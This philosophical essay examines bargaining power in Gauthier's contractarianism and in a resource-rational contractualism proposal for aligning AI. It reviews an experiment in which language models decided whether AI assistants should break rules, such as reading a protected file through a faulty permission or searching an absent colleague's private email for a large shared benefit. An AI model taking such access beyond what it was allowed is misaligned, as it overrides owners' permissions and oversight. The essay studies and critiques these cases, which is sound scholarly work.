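A rule that measures everything from the initial position can be no fairer than that position. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejected two existing ways of setting it. James Buchanan had used what people end up with when they do not cooperate, which can include the proceeds of robbery. John Harsanyi had used the threat point, as in Nash's model of 1953. Gauthier replaced both with the condition that nobody may better their own position by worsening someone else's. He called this the proviso, after John Locke's requirement that people who take unowned goods leave "enough, and as good" for others.

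Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*, describes the test for whether I have worsened your situation, which compares it with what you could expect if I were absent. If you would do better without me, I have worsened it. If you would do just as badly, I have only failed to improve it, which the proviso permits.

Gauthier illustrated the need for the proviso with a story about masters and slaves. Forcing the slaves to work burdens the masters and harms the slaves. Both groups would gain if the masters stopped using force and the slaves kept serving them voluntarily, so both have a reason to agree. But once the force ends, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving.

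Suppose a slave's work produces goods worth 100 dollars. The master takes them all and spends 20 on overseers, which leaves him with 80. The slave gets nothing and suffers beatings that are as bad for him as losing 20 dollars, so he is at −20. With slavery as the disagreement point, ending the violence creates a gain of 40, which the two split equally. The master now has 100 and the slave has 0. The slave has agreed to work for nothing in return for no longer being beaten. But with the overseers gone, he could work for himself and keep the whole 100.

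Gauthier makes the same point about a person who seizes the products of someone's labour and then proposes a deal. In a passage quoted in the blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), the victim replies, "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply." This defence of the proviso relies on the prediction that people will not willingly keep terms they accepted only because of past coercion, rather than starting from the assumption that slavery or theft is unjust.

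### What the proviso does to the 100 dollars

The proviso cancels the gain from a harmful threat. In the earlier example, party 1 raised its share from 50 to 60 by threatening to spend 5 dollars on an act that would cost party 2 another 25. Party 2 would be better off in party 1's absence than if the threat were carried out, so the threatened harm cannot count toward the disagreement point. That point returns to (0, 0), and the split returns to 50/50.

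The proviso makes a larger correction for theft. Suppose party 1 has 40 dollars to fall back on only because it took them from party 2. Without the correction, party 1 gets 70 dollars and party 2 gets 30. Under the proviso, the 40 dollars go back to party 2 before the bargaining starts, so the disagreement point becomes (0, 40) and party 2 gets 70 dollars.

But suppose party 1 could earn 40 dollars by working alone, without making anyone worse off. Party 2 has nothing to fall back on, and would still have nothing if party 1 had never existed. The proviso allows this starting point, so the split stays at 70/30.

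Gauthier's supporters can reasonably defend that result, since the two parties share the gains from working together equally. Whether this is fair to party 2 depends partly on why party 1 has such a good alternative.

### Talent, wealth and need still set the terms

Party 1 might owe its 40 dollars to hard work, a rare talent, an inheritance or a good school. The proviso treats all of these alike as long as nobody was robbed. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on contractarianism objects that unequal natural talents could bring domination back even if one removed every trace of past domination. Rawls's later passage excludes native endowments for a similar reason.

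Gauthier's proviso also fails to remove the disadvantage of being poor. When party 2 was poor and neither party had an alternative, Gauthier's rule gave party 2 only 38 of the 100 dollars. The proviso would not change this result, because nobody had harmed party 2.

The professor has not harmed the student by caring less about their joint paper. With the earlier figures for their dispute, they would follow Gauthier's rule by drawing lots that give her the job ten times in eleven. The employer of a desperate, badly paid worker has not harmed the worker under this test either, unless the employer caused the desperation.

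The older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* mentions an even harder case. A man might sell himself into slavery to pay his debts, and both he and his master might gain. Unlike in Gauthier's story about slaves, no violence comes before the agreement, yet most people think it is morally wrong. Mutual benefit does not seem to be enough to make an agreement moral, even when no one was coerced beforehand.

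Affection can be a weakness in a bargain as well. If one parent cannot bear to see a child neglected and the other can, the first will end up doing most of the childcare. According to the contractarianism entry, Susan Dimock worries that a contract which counts people's concern for others will let the less caring party exploit it, and that this particularly threatens women, whom many cultures train to put others first. Gauthier avoids the problem by assuming that the bargainers take no interest in one another's interests. But Donald Hubin argued that real people do have such concerns and may not keep an agreement designed for people who lack them.

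### People with nothing to offer

A party that contributes less also gets a smaller share. If party 1 can make 90 dollars alone and the two can make 100 together, party 1 gets 95 and party 2 gets 5. If party 2 adds nothing, it gets nothing. If party 2 needs care that costs more than it can contribute, party 1 does better without any agreement.

Another complaint is that the contract may exclude some people entirely, not just give them low shares. To be included, a person must be able to contribute something or at least threaten the stability of the arrangement. Critics such as Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum find it unacceptable that this could leave out severely disabled people, the global poor and animals. Kittay adds that the contract will tend to underestimate the needs of those who care for dependent people. The rule is also somewhat perverse, because a helpless person would improve their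 moral position by becoming dangerous.

Defenders have tried to bring these people back in. Lawrence Becker argued that most disabled people already contribute, or could with suitable accommodation, and that everyone has reason to support insurance for those who cannot. His first point corrects a mistake about who can contribute, but the insurance argument runs into a difficulty. Suppose care costs 1,000 dollars, ten people in a hundred already need it, and each of the other ninety has a 2 percent chance of needing it. An equal premium would be 118 dollars, but the cover's expected value to a healthy person is only 20 dollars. A self-interested bargainer who knows she is healthy would probably refuse to pay.

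Leslie Francis and Anita Silvers suggested that people who depend on others can contribute in another way, by helping to build a climate of trust that makes cooperation easier for everyone. That may be true, but it would be a strange reason for feeding someone, and it leaves out anyone too ill to trust others. Andrew Cohen proposed that animals could gain protection indirectly. For example, Bob could refuse to make a contract with Jane unless she accepts direct duties to his dog, Rosko. Rosko then has moral protection, but a stray with no one to bargain for it does not.

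### Is the proviso already a moral rule?

Contractarians want to derive moral rules from agreement, so it matters where they get any rule that limits the parties' initial bargaining positions. According to the contractarianism entry, without such a rule the parties may end up with what Rawls called "to each according to his threat advantage", but if the rule is a moral one, some of morality existed before the agreement and it is unclear what the agreement adds.

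*Providing for Rights*, an essay in the collection *Contractarianism and Rational Choice*, argues that Gauthier ends up relying on the second option. Past predation can make it rational to accept a deal that few people would call just. Gauthier rules out such deals by starting from the situation that would exist if the bargainers had never violated each other's rights. The essay describes it as surprising that a contractarian should rest his theory on natural rights.

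Gauthier would answer with his argument about compliance, which explains why the slave won't keep a bad bargain but does less to explain why the master should offer a good one. In the numerical example, the master has 80 dollars under slavery. If bargaining starts without coercion, he gets some of the slave's product only if he has something useful to exchange for it, and he may well end up with less. If he is purely self-interested and can keep the slaves under control, he has no reason to agree to start there. Condemning him for that seems to require the moral claim that he had no right to the 80 dollars.

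*Liberties, Not Rights* argues that even if one accepts the proviso as a moral principle, it does not yield the property rights that Gauthier draws from it. The proviso gives people wide freedom to use physical materials but few rights to stop others from interfering. This matters for the 70/30 split because party 1 can depend on the 40 dollars as an alternative only if other people have to leave that money alone.

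### Would fairer terms last?

The best-known reply to these critics is that terms which ignore real power may not hold. If an arbitrator awards party 1 only 30 dollars when it can get 40 elsewhere, party 1 will leave, and the award will not help party 2. Ken Binmore, who built a theory of justice on bargaining, wanted a social contract to be an equilibrium, so that nobody could gain by breaking it alone. Michael Moehler and Ryan Muldoon have used Nash's bargaining problem to ask how people with very different values can live together in peace.

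This is a serious argument, but it doesn't go far enough to justify the 70/30 split. As in the alternating-offers model, an even division is enough to keep party 1 from leaving for 40 dollars. Stability therefore requires that party 1 get at least 40 dollars, but it doesn't settle how to divide the other 60. Party 1 may still hold out for more, and a contract that people keep trying to renegotiate is not very stable. The game-theory entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the Nash solution may do well here, since applying it again within smaller groups does not reopen the division. That favors the Nash solution over other formulas, but it gives no reason to think the disagreement point is fair.

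Concern for stability can also help the weaker party. In *Contractualism and radical pluralism*, Southwood discusses Muldoon's version of the social contract, in which people bargain from their actual positions without any proviso. Southwood argues that someone who accepts bad terms because of past injustice will look for chances to break them unseen and to undermine them. Even a designer concerned with stability therefore has a reason to correct for past wrongs. People might also resent terms that reflect inherited wealth or desperate need. Southwood also thinks that a theory tailored to an unjust world can make undue concessions to that injustice.

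Moehler's theory partly answers the complaint about need. He uses the Nash solution but adds a minimum that each party must receive. With a floor of 35 dollars, for example, the 70/30 split would become 65/35. People who cannot live on their share have little reason to keep the peace, so stability is a reason for a floor. But this reason applies only to people whose discontent could cause trouble, so the theory leaves those who can neither contribute nor disrupt anything unprotected.

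### A reason for the strong

Gauthier's supporters can also ask the critics what they would tell the drummer. Rawls can tell him that taking every evening is unfair, but this will persuade him only if he already cares about fairness. Gauthier hoped to find reasons that would persuade someone who did not.

Gauthier's argument concerns people who are tempted to break their agreements. Suppose two people get 2 each if both keep an agreement and 1 each if both break it, while a lone cheat gets 3 and the victim gets 0. Someone who always takes the best option available at the moment will cheat. Gauthier recommends a disposition he calls constrained maximisation: cooperating with people who share the disposition and protecting oneself against everyone else. If people can recognise each other's dispositions, two constrained maximisers get 2 each, while a habitual cheat finds no victims and gets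 1.

Critics doubt that people can read each other so well, or that it stays rational to keep a promise once they would gain more by breaking it. Moehler argues that Gauthier's account of rational choice already includes morality. Even if the argument succeeds, it only gives the strong a reason to keep agreements from which they gain. The drummer still has no reason to make an agreement, and party 1 has no reason to accept 50 dollars when it could bargain for 70.

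The designer of an AI system that acts on simulated agreements could have it recommend an even split even if the stronger party would have rejected one in real talks. The stronger party might then ignore the advice or stop using the system, so the need for compliance still limits what the system can achieve in practice. The designer can take account of that limit without treating the stronger party's terms as fair.

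Gauthier himself later gave up the idea that morality comes from a bargain between people who each try to maximise their own gain. In a 2013 article, "Twenty-Five On", he described the parties as rational cooperators who do not want to leave any benefits of cooperation unused. They look for an outcome that nobody could improve for one party without making another worse off. To choose among such outcomes, they calculate each party's proportionate gain:

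(share − cooperative minimum) / (cooperative maximum − cooperative minimum).

A party's minimum is what it has with none of the benefits of cooperation, and its maximum is what it has with all of them. The new rule makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible.

This revision answers critics who thought that bargaining between maximisers was the wrong model of moral reasoning, but it does not change the shares. A party's proportionate gain is 1 minus its relative concession, so making the smallest gain as large as possible is the same as making the largest concession as small as possible. When party 1 can earn 40 dollars alone, the split is still 70/30.

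## Where does bargaining power enter current AI designs?

Gauthier's revised rule still measures each party's gain from a starting point, and so does the AI version of resource-rational contractualism. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine and colleagues score an arrangement x, which can be a single action or a set of rules, with the Nash product for everyone it affects:

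Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x).

Each Δu is what a person gets under the arrangement minus what they would get at the "non-cooperative baseline", another name for the disagreement point.

Since finding the best arrangement directly usually takes too much effort, Levine and colleagues want the system to pick the method m, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation, that maximises the expected value of

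(product of gains under m) − (cost of m).

Simulating a negotiation is worthwhile if the system expects the increase in the product to outweigh drawbacks such as computing time, the difficulty of storing a complicated rule and the expense of asking people what they want.

### An unspecified baseline

The paper doesn't specify the baseline. Suppose a day's work produces goods worth $100, and an AI system has to suggest how the worker and the employer should divide them. If the baseline is a day on which nobody works, both start from $0 and the Nash solution is 50/50. But the baseline could be what each would have if they failed to agree. If the worker could earn $10 from odd jobs and the employer could hire someone else and keep $70, only $20 is left to share. Each gets half of that on top of what they could have had without a deal, so the worker ends up with $20 and the employer with $80.

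Both are reasonable readings of "non-cooperative". Levine and colleagues' definition of a contract comes closer to the second, because it requires each person to expect to do better in the contract than with their best outside option. But this is a condition for joining, and the alternating-offers model showed that an outside option can limit what a person will accept without affecting the rest of the division. The system's designer has to choose a reading, and the choice changes the worker's daily pay by 30 dollars.

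The same definition excludes agreements that rest on deception, manipulation or coercion. Suppose the employer threatens to spread lies about the worker if the talks fail, which would lower the worker's fallback from 10 to −10. The threat would reduce the worker's share from 20 dollars to 10. A ban on coercion restores the 20 dollars but does not raise the share to 50, because the worker's lack of a better job is not a threat from anyone.

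The formula can also give a high score to arrangements that hurt people. If two people each lose 10, the product is −10 × −10 = 100, while a gain of 5 each gives 25. With three people, an arrangement in which two lose 10 each and the third gains 1 also scores 100, while one in which all three gain 4 scores 64. Nash avoided this by considering only agreements that leave neither party below its disagreement utility. Levine and colleagues' definition of a contract implies the same restriction, but a programmer who copied only the formula would leave it out.

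Requiring everyone to gain on average isn't quite enough when a plan's effects are uncertain, because the system maximises the expected product of people's gains. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a plan costing two people 9 each or benefiting them by 10 each. The expected product is (81 + 100)/2 = 90.5, although each person gains only 0.5 on average. A plan certain to benefit each of them by 9 scores 81, so the system would choose the gamble unless it averaged each person's gains before multiplying.

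Subtracting a cost from the product also means that changing the units of one person's utility can change which method the system uses, though in Nash's theory it never changes the agreement. Suppose following a rule would give two people gains of 10 each, for a product of 100, and simulating a negotiation would give them 12 each, for a product of 144. If the simulation's cost is 50 higher than the rule's, the system follows the rule. Doubling one person's utility numbers raises the products to 200 and 288, so the system runs the simulation instead. If the designer measured gains in dollars, a dispute between two rich people could get a full simulation when the same dispute between two poor people got a quick rule.

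### How each method can carry leverage

Levine and colleagues describe methods that differ in two ways. First, the system can simulate a negotiation, have real people negotiate, or reuse an old answer. Second, the agreement can be about a single case, the weight each person's welfare should have, or a general rule. Bargaining power can enter through any of these options, but in different ways.

In the simplest simulated negotiation that Levine and colleagues mention, the system picks whatever gives the bargainers the largest total benefit and ignores their outside options. A more complex version includes those options and models what each party thinks the other is thinking. More computation can therefore make the result follow the balance of power more closely. The system saves the methods that need the most computation for unusual, high-stakes cases. It might therefore use a turn-taking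 rule to assign an ordinary chore to the student or the professor, but settle a dispute that could decide the student's career with a simulation in which her need weakens her bargaining position.

The parties could instead agree on how much each person's welfare should count, and the system would then choose the action with the highest weighted total. *Resource-rational contractualism*, a psychology article by Levine and colleagues, explains people's uneven concern for others partly by differences in bargaining power. It suggests that we might feel stronger obligations to people who have many alternative relationships than to people who have few. Suppose the student's welfare counts for half as much as the professor's because the student needs the relationship more. She asks for a reference letter that would benefit her by 6, while the effort of writing it would burden the professor by 4.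 The professor should write it if their welfare counts equally. But because the student's weak position in past dealings halved her weight, her benefit counts as only 3 and the professor should refuse.

Levine and colleagues call equal weights a reasonable default for AI systems, though they allow other weights that suit a system's function. Equal weights would keep leverage out of this method. But the student and the professor might not have agreed on equal weights if they had bargained over them, so the default needs a justification other than their agreement.

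Levine and colleagues think universalization, the method of asking what would happen if everyone followed a rule, may help explain why people apply egalitarian rules even when one party has the advantage. Over many situations, a person will sometimes be in the stronger position and sometimes in the weaker one, or may not know which to expect. Someone who expects to be the stronger party half the time will average 50 dollars under either a 70/30 rule or an even split, so they lose nothing by agreeing to the even split. Someone who expects to be stronger nine times out of ten averages 66 dollars under the 70/30 rule and would lose 16 dollars by agreeing to the even split. Universalization therefore reduces leverage only to the extent that people switch between the stronger and weaker positions or don't know which one they will be in.

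A rule can also apply to everyone and still favour the stronger party. An example is the rule that, in any pair of collaborators, whoever needs the paper more fills in the forms. In the AI version, the simulated parties accept or reject a rule using criteria the designer specified in advance, so the designer again decides how much power matters.

The methods that need the least computation reuse old answers. Levine and colleagues note that developers already use precedents when they train language models on examples of human judgments. If people struck the original bargain on unequal terms, the stored rule can preserve those terms long after the inequality has ended. Suppose tenants in a town accepted responsibility for all repairs during a housing shortage. A system that follows the resulting custom never calculates anyone's leverage, so the leverage is harder to detect. Levine and colleagues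 propose taking rules from democratic processes with political legitimacy, which would help tenants who had a vote but little money.

### When the stronger party wants to renegotiate

Stored rules can also protect people with little leverage. Levine and colleagues imagine two coworkers who both want a newly vacated office. An existing rule might give it to the more senior one. The junior coworker has a reason to question the rule if they suspect they would do better in a new negotiation, perhaps because they have a job offer elsewhere. Levine and colleagues also list unusual situations and high stakes as reasons people renegotiate.

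If an AI system reconsiders rules in unusual, important cases, the junior colleague has an incentive to describe the case as unusual and important. The senior colleague has the opposite incentive but may not be the one talking to the system.

Another example in the AI paper raises the same concern. A town bans noise after 10 p.m., but all the neighbours have agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve. Levine and colleagues reasonably argue that a system that knew about the agreement and understood the ban's purpose could justify an exception. But suppose one neighbour rents her house from the host. Under the ordinary rule, she wouldn't have to give an answer at all. When asked to agree to an exception, she might say yes because she can't risk annoying her landlord, even if the landlord has never threatened her.

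Levine and colleagues also want personal AI agents to follow their users' wishes only within limits, which an agent could find by estimating what everyone affected would accept. They add that no agent should severely or permanently harm other people. But short of such harm, the limit is looser when the other person is desperate. A landlord's agent could ask more of a tenant who has nowhere else to go than of one who could easily move.

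### An experiment on breaking rules

Levine and colleagues tested whether language models could use these methods when instructed to. They developed the instructions on their first 130 cases, which were variations on the story about Hank and his neighbour. In the "hard" cases, the stranger offers a huge sum for a trivial act, such as a million dollars for replacing one flower in the neighbour's flowerbed with a plastic one. In the "easy" cases, he offers a tiny sum for serious damage, such as ten cents for pouring concrete down the drains.

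The main test used 240 cases about AI agents, half hard and half easy. In one hard case, an assistant needs a single figure from a collaborator's protected file for a grant proposal worth a million dollars, and a faulty setting lets it read the file while the owner, Dr. Chen, is away. In the easy version, the assistant is looking for a date for a minor footnote, the file contains confidential genetic data, and Chen could lose his licence to do genetic research if the assistant opens it.

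The authors set the correct answers themselves, according to what would benefit everyone involved. The answer was yes in every hard case, where mutual benefit requires breaking a rule, and no in every easy one. They gave four models from 2025 (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) four kinds of instructions:

- The minimal version asked only for a yes or no.
- The rule-based version had the model find a few obvious rules and apply them.
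- The bargaining version had it list the people affected and the possible actions, and then simulate a negotiation.
- The resource-rational version had it choose between rules and bargaining according to how unusual the case was and how much was at stake.

With the rule-based instructions, the models used few tokens and did well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. With simulated bargaining, they were almost perfectly accurate on both but used the most tokens. The resource-rational instructions came in between, with models usually following rules in easy cases and switching to bargaining more often in hard ones. With the minimal instructions, the models used very few tokens and were still reasonably accurate, though noticeably less so in the hard cases. The smallest model, o4-mini, benefited most from the resource-rational instructions.

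The results show that a short instruction can get a model to spend more effort where a simple rule fails. They are weaker evidence that simulated bargaining finds the morally right answer. Levine and colleagues defined the right answer as the mutually beneficial one and then instructed the models to maximise mutual benefit, so the high score mainly shows that the models followed the instruction. A model could also have scored perfectly without simulating anything, by saying yes whenever a large, shared benefit came with a small harm. Levine and colleagues call for a wider range of moral conflicts and for cases more typical of what AI agents meet. The 240 cases also contain far fewer distinct situations than their number suggests, because they were written with the help of Gemini, which produced three slightly different versions of each story.

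### What the experiment leaves out

Levine and colleagues varied the rule at stake, the harm, the benefit and who received it. They did not list bargaining power as a variable, and none of the example cases in the appendix changes how well someone could manage without an agreement. The yes-or-no format would also hide much of the effect of bargaining power, which matters most when deciding how much each person should get. A model can approve of swapping the flower without considering whether the neighbour should get half of the million dollars or just the price of a new flower.

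In the story about Dr. Chen, the grant goes to a colleague's research group, and the story doesn't specify what he would gain. If he gains nothing, the Nash product is zero. The correct answer is yes only if we assume he has some interest in the group's success.

Leverage does seem to affect another of the hard cases. To keep a project on schedule, an AI assistant needs to search for one old work message in the private email archive of Chloe, a team member who is away on an urgent family trip. The project's success would bring the team a bonus pool of $1.2 million and guarantee everyone's job for two years. In its simulated negotiation, DeepSeek R1 reasoned that Chloe would probably consent because she had a stake in that success, including job security and the bonus.

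Chloe would plausibly agree, and the intrusion is small. But she would agree partly because she might otherwise lose her job. If she had a permanent post, she could refuse more easily. A test of leverage could vary only her job security and keep the email and the intrusion the same. If a model approved the search more readily when her job was less secure, it would be treating her insecurity as a reason to give her less privacy.

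Several assumptions in the bargaining instructions could make this more likely. The bargainers have perfect information about the case, so Chloe can't hide how badly she needs the job. The decision sets no precedent, so she can't hold out for a rule that would protect her next time. The model must also accept the bargainers' decision as the moral answer and ignore its earlier assumptions about rights and virtue. But the imagined bargainers want to maximise mutual benefit, which may make them gentler than real negotiators. The experiment can't show which influence is stronger, because it never tests a conflict between a person's need and their fair treatment.

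### The worker and the baker

Levine and colleagues are more open about unequal bargains in the psychology article. They note that, for the desperate, badly paid worker, the Nash solution predicts an agreement in the employer's favour. In the numerical example above, a worker who receives 20 of the 100 dollars gains the same amount over the baseline as the employer does, so the split is not unfair by the formula's measure.

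Levine and colleagues do not defend the arrangement. They observe that many people probably find the libertarian idea that any voluntary agreement is acceptable appealing, and they think their theory explains this part of moral thinking well. They say that contract theories often treat the opposing belief, that everyone has equal rights whatever their bargaining position, as lying outside agreement. But they suggest that such beliefs might come from general standards that people once agreed on and now apply to everyone.

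That suggestion may be right about where the belief came from, but it does not settle what should happen when the standard and the bargain conflict. A psychologist can leave the worker's case out of a theory, but an AI system that helps write the worker's contract has to recommend some wage, even if it copies what similar employers pay.

Levine and colleagues offer another partial defence. People often accept unequal shares when one person has put in more effort, has more ability or deserves more, and bargaining theory would predict this if those qualities indicate bargaining power. Ability often brings bargaining power, but effort and desert are less reliable guides to it. The student, for instance, put in as much effort as the professor but had less bargaining power.

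The poor customer has some bargaining power over the rich baker, because the baker still wants money. Suppose the loaf is worth 1 dollar to the baker and the customer would pay at most 5. For such small sums, the Nash price is about halfway between, or 3 dollars. A hungrier customer who would pay up to 9 dollars pays 5 for the same loaf, while one so short of money that they would pay at most 3 dollars pays 2. These effects are opposed, so a customer who is both hungry and poor may pay more or less than someone who is neither.

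The bargain fails completely when the customer has no money and nothing else to trade. Levine and colleagues write that the belief that such people still have basic rights is a challenge for contractualist theories in general, both those that describe how people make moral judgments and those that recommend how they should. They say their own theory, in its present form, does not cover these judgments. The AI proposal uses the same idea of mutual benefit, so unless its designers add protection from some other source, a person with nothing to offer is protected only if the system chooses a rule that happens to protect them.

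### The critics of 2026

Levine and colleagues first published the psychology article online in October 2024. In June 2026, the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on it, several of which emphasized the point about unequal bargains.

Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, criticise the article for treating contractarianism and contractualism as one family. They argue that moral judgments in unequal relationships depend on standards of fairness and justification that go beyond strategic self-interest. This is a fair objection to the wide use of the word "contractualist", because the people in the article's idealised bargain are trying to do well for themselves, and that aim does not require the employer to justify the worker's wage to the worker.

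Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, reach a similar conclusion from research on justice. They write that a comprehensive theory has to cover both what people would agree to given their alternatives and whether the existing distribution of resources and power is just. The Nash formula can't answer the second question because it takes the disagreement point as given. Mullen and Bauman also point out that people sometimes divide things by contribution, sometimes equally and sometimes by need. Under a rule of need, the customer's hunger would be a reason to charge less.

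Mullen and Bauman also note that people tend to overestimate how fair their own position is and how readily others will agree with it, and that talking to the other side does not always correct this. An AI system that learned about a dispute from only one party could easily simulate an agreement that suited that party. Mullen and Bauman also describe research in which fair procedures, which include giving people a chance to speak, led people to accept outcomes they would otherwise have rejected. People who are only simulated don't get that chance, so they may be less willing to accept the result than if they had taken part.

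Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked people about two scenarios with outcomes that bargaining theory treats as rational. More than 80 percent judged the outcome immoral in one scenario, and "immoral" was the most common answer in the other. This counts against any general claim that people regard rational bargains as moral. It is less clear how much it shows about leverage, because people can condemn a deal for what the parties do as well as for how they divide the gains. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman, in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, note that impartiality may require people to set aside differences in power.

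Stanford and Poulin raise a deeper objection in *The difference between street parking and slavery*. They argue that people experience moral obligations as imposed from outside, and do not feel free to change or ignore them as they might the terms of a bargain. Levine and colleagues give a parking restriction as an example of a negotiable rule. Few people would consider a ban on slavery negotiable, even if a debtor and a future master would both gain from an exception.

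Levine and colleagues could respond that rules work better when people regard them as fixed. That may explain why some rules feel fixed, but an AI system built on their theory would still have a procedure for reopening rules when the benefits seemed large enough. It would need more than mutual benefit to distinguish the parking restriction from the ban on slavery.

Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the article understates how many ordinary moral judgments its theory has trouble explaining, including those about animals and future generations. People who do not yet exist cannot offer anything or refuse to cooperate. If an AI system included them in a simulated negotiation, its designer would have to invent a bargaining position for them and could choose how strong to make it.

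*Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, the reply by Levine, Chater and colleagues, credits the commentaries with clarifying the theory's limitations and uses them to revise the theory. Another contribution to the discussion would keep the framework for AI but centre it on impartial deliberation. The original AI proposal leaves room for this change. In a footnote, Levine and colleagues say the system could aim at something other than mutual benefit, and they list Scanlon's test of what nobody could reasonably reject among the alternatives.

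## Do people and language models side with the stronger party?

A designer could train an AI system on ordinary people's moral judgments instead of using the Nash formula. Bargaining power would still affect the system's answers if people take it into account, and several experiments indicate that they do.

### The ring in the well

Le Pargneux and Cushman ran five preregistered studies. They recruited 3,025 people in the United States online and kept the 2,802 who passed an attention check. Each story in the studies describes two men who would both benefit if one of them did something unpleasant. In one, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well, and Sam has dropped a cheap watch down the same well. To get their things back, one of them has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. If nobody goes, Frank loses far more than Sam, so Sam has more bargaining power.

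Participants in the first study rated, from 0 to 100, how morally appropriate it would be for one man to ask the other to go. A rating of 50 meant neither appropriate nor inappropriate. Some participants judged Sam asking Frank, and others judged Frank asking Sam. Across seven stories, ratings averaged 60 for the stronger party's request and 42 for the weaker party's. The effect size, d, was 0.67. It is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, and psychologists usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

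In the second study, one man flatly refused to do the job, so the other did it. Participants rated the stronger party's refusal 53 on average and the weaker party's 32 (d = 0.81). Since 53 is close to neutral, the gap reflects disapproval of the weaker party's refusal more than approval of the stronger party's. Study 4 repeated the refusals with five scales, including blame and moral character, and participants judged the weaker man more harshly on all of them. They rated his moral character 34 and the stronger man's 47, though both had refused the same job.

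Le Pargneux and Cushman also expected people to judge the weaker party more harshly the more he had at stake. In Study 3, Frank had lost a bracelet, a gold chain or his wedding ring, depending on the version. In another story, Matt would get a bonus of $1,000, $10,000 or $100,000 if he and a colleague closed a deal. The size of the stakes made almost no difference. Ratings of the weaker party's refusal averaged 33 with the lowest stakes and 31 with the highest (d = 0.06). Le Pargneux and Cushman conclude that people respond to who has more bargaining power, but not to how much more.

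That may be right, but a single chore is a poor test of it. Suppose either man would lose 4 units of utility by making the climb, and they can draw lots for it. If the ring and the watch mattered equally, the Nash solution would be a coin toss. If the ring matters 2 units more to Frank than the watch does to Sam, Frank should go three times in four. If it matters 4 more, or 4,000 more, Frank should always go. The versions in Study 3 probably all lie well past that point, so someone who followed the formula exactly would also have given flat ratings. An experiment on whether people respond to the size of an advantage needs something divisible, such as money.

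### Should whoever benefits more do more?

Participants may have felt that whoever benefits more should do more of the work, without thinking about bargaining. Le Pargneux and Cushman find it plausible that many participants consciously asked who had more at stake, and add in a footnote that even an egalitarian theory such as Scanlon's might accept that principle.

The stories make this reading plausible because the party with less bargaining power is often not the worse-off person. In one, two men share a canoe that is about to tip over, and the weaker party has very expensive camera equipment on board, while his friend has only a lunch bag. In another story, Matt is the weaker party because only he stands to gain a large bonus. This story produced the widest gap in the second study. Participants gave his colleague a rating of 69 for refusing to rush to the airport for a signature and gave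 Matt 21 for the same refusal, which few people would call siding with the powerful.

Study 5 is closer to the case of the student and the professor. It used five new stories in which the two men differed mainly in their alternatives. In one, Brian and George need to finalise a deal, and one of them must spend a day travelling to the other's office. Brian could make a similar deal with someone else, but George has no suitable alternative, and losing the deal would put his company at risk. The effects were smaller in this study. Requests averaged 54.5 for the stronger party and 51.9 for the weaker one (d = 0.13), and refusals averaged 41 and 32 (d = 0.44, although a table in Le Pargneux and Cushman's supplement gives 0.40).

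The effect shrank in the stories where the weaker party was more often struggling, which suggests that simply matching effort to benefit explains part of the earlier results. The comparison is rough, though, because the two sets of stories differ in other ways. One story from the first set also depends on each person's alternatives. Two colleagues share a taxi, and whoever is dropped off second gets home later. Without the taxi, one could take a two-hour train and the other a train of little more than an hour. This story produced medium effects, 0.59 for requests and 0.52 for refusals. In Study 5, a story about broken heating before a snowstorm showed no clear effect, perhaps because readers assumed that the man who would be stuck in the cold had an unstated reason for not calling the repair company himself.

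Le Pargneux and Cushman also think it unlikely that participants were trying to maximise total welfare, because this would require fairly sophisticated reasoning about other people's utilities and would make the match with bargaining theory a coincidence.

For an AI designer, the choice between these explanations matters less than it seems. Like the student, George benefits more only because his position without a deal is worse, so a system following either line of reasoning would send him on the journey.

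The studies were also limited to 12 stories about one-off encounters between men with common American names, and some of the largest effects came from business deals. Participants had no personal stake in their answers. No story asked the weaker party to accept terms that would leave him worse off than no deal. Le Pargneux and Cushman expect people to condemn such terms as extortion, so their results support some tolerance of leverage, but only within mutually beneficial deals.

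### Negotiations and donations

In *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral intuitions about resource divisions*, a preprint by Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 887 participants judged the morally best way to split a fixed amount of money between two other people, one of whom was in a better position. Dividing money avoids the problem with the single chore. The two people faced a take-it-or-leave-it negotiation in the first study and could trade with a third party in the second. In both studies, judgments overwhelmingly favoured the advantaged person, and classic bargaining models predicted the preferred splits very precisely.

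The researchers then turned the money into a donation and kept the rest of the situation as similar as possible. Nobody had to agree to anything, so the better-placed person had no leverage. Participants' judgments reversed, and they now favoured the disadvantaged person or an equal division.

*Hard bargains and even splits* extends the finding to 6,304 participants in nine countries. It again used two studies, one with a negotiation between two people and one with a negotiation involving a third party. In both, judgments about the best split closely followed bargaining power. The judgments reversed when one person gave the money away instead of negotiating. The results make it much less likely that the pattern is specific to Americans.

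The reversal shows that participants noticed the inequality in both settings. They favoured the better-placed person only when the split required that person's agreement. This is awkward for virtual bargaining as an AI design, because imagining a negotiation makes agreement necessary, and that is when people accept leverage. A system that handled every moral question this way could favour the better-placed person in cases that people would treat more like a donation. It is unclear whether the case of the student and the professor is closer to a negotiation or a donation. They have to agree on who submits the paper, but many people would expect a professor to help a student without calculating what she would lose from a refusal.

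Asking the weaker party would not necessarily help. Le Pargneux and Cushman review earlier experiments with economic games, in which players with more power typically kept more money and thought this was fair. Disadvantaged players often agreed that some unequal splits were fair, and in some studies their sense of fairness went against their own interests. If a system learned only from the people in a dispute, both sides might therefore tell it that the stronger one deserves more.

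### What a model could learn from these judgments

Suppose a developer trains a language model to predict ratings like these and rewards it for giving advice that people would rate highly. The training data contain the same refusal twice, once from Brian, with an average rating of 44, and once from George, with 30. The model would learn to rate the refusal as more acceptable when it comes from someone with other business partners. If George later asks whether he may decline to travel, the model would be more likely to tell him to go than if Brian had asked. It would do this without needing to simulate a negotiation or having a bargaining formula written into it.

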